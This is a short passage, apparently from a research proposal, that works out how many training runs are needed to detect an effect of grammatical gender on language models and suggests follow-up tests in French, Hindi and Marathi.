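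The test needs enough runs of each system to distinguish these results. If, for illustration, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, D would have a standard deviation of √(4 × 2²) = 4 points, because it combines four accuracies. The margin of error would then be about 8 points with one run of each system, which is as large as the effect, and about 2.5 points with ten runs of each.

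Training four systems ten times on each of five versions of the text takes 200 runs, which is feasible with small models. If D is large, the French version with an invented neuter should show a matching shift towards the pronoun rule. Researchers could then look for the same pattern in Hindi and Marathi, since Marathi has a natural neuter.
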